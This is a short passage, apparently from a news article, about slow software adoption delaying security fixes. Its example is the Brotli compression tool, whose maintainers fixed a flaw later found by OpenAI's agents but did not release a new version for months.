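Slow adoption can also delay fixes. The programmers who maintain Brotli, the compression tool in which OpenAI's agents found a flaw, had corrected the underlying mistake in its source code in February 2026, before anyone knew it was a security risk. But they did not release a new version at the time, so users did not get the fix for months.
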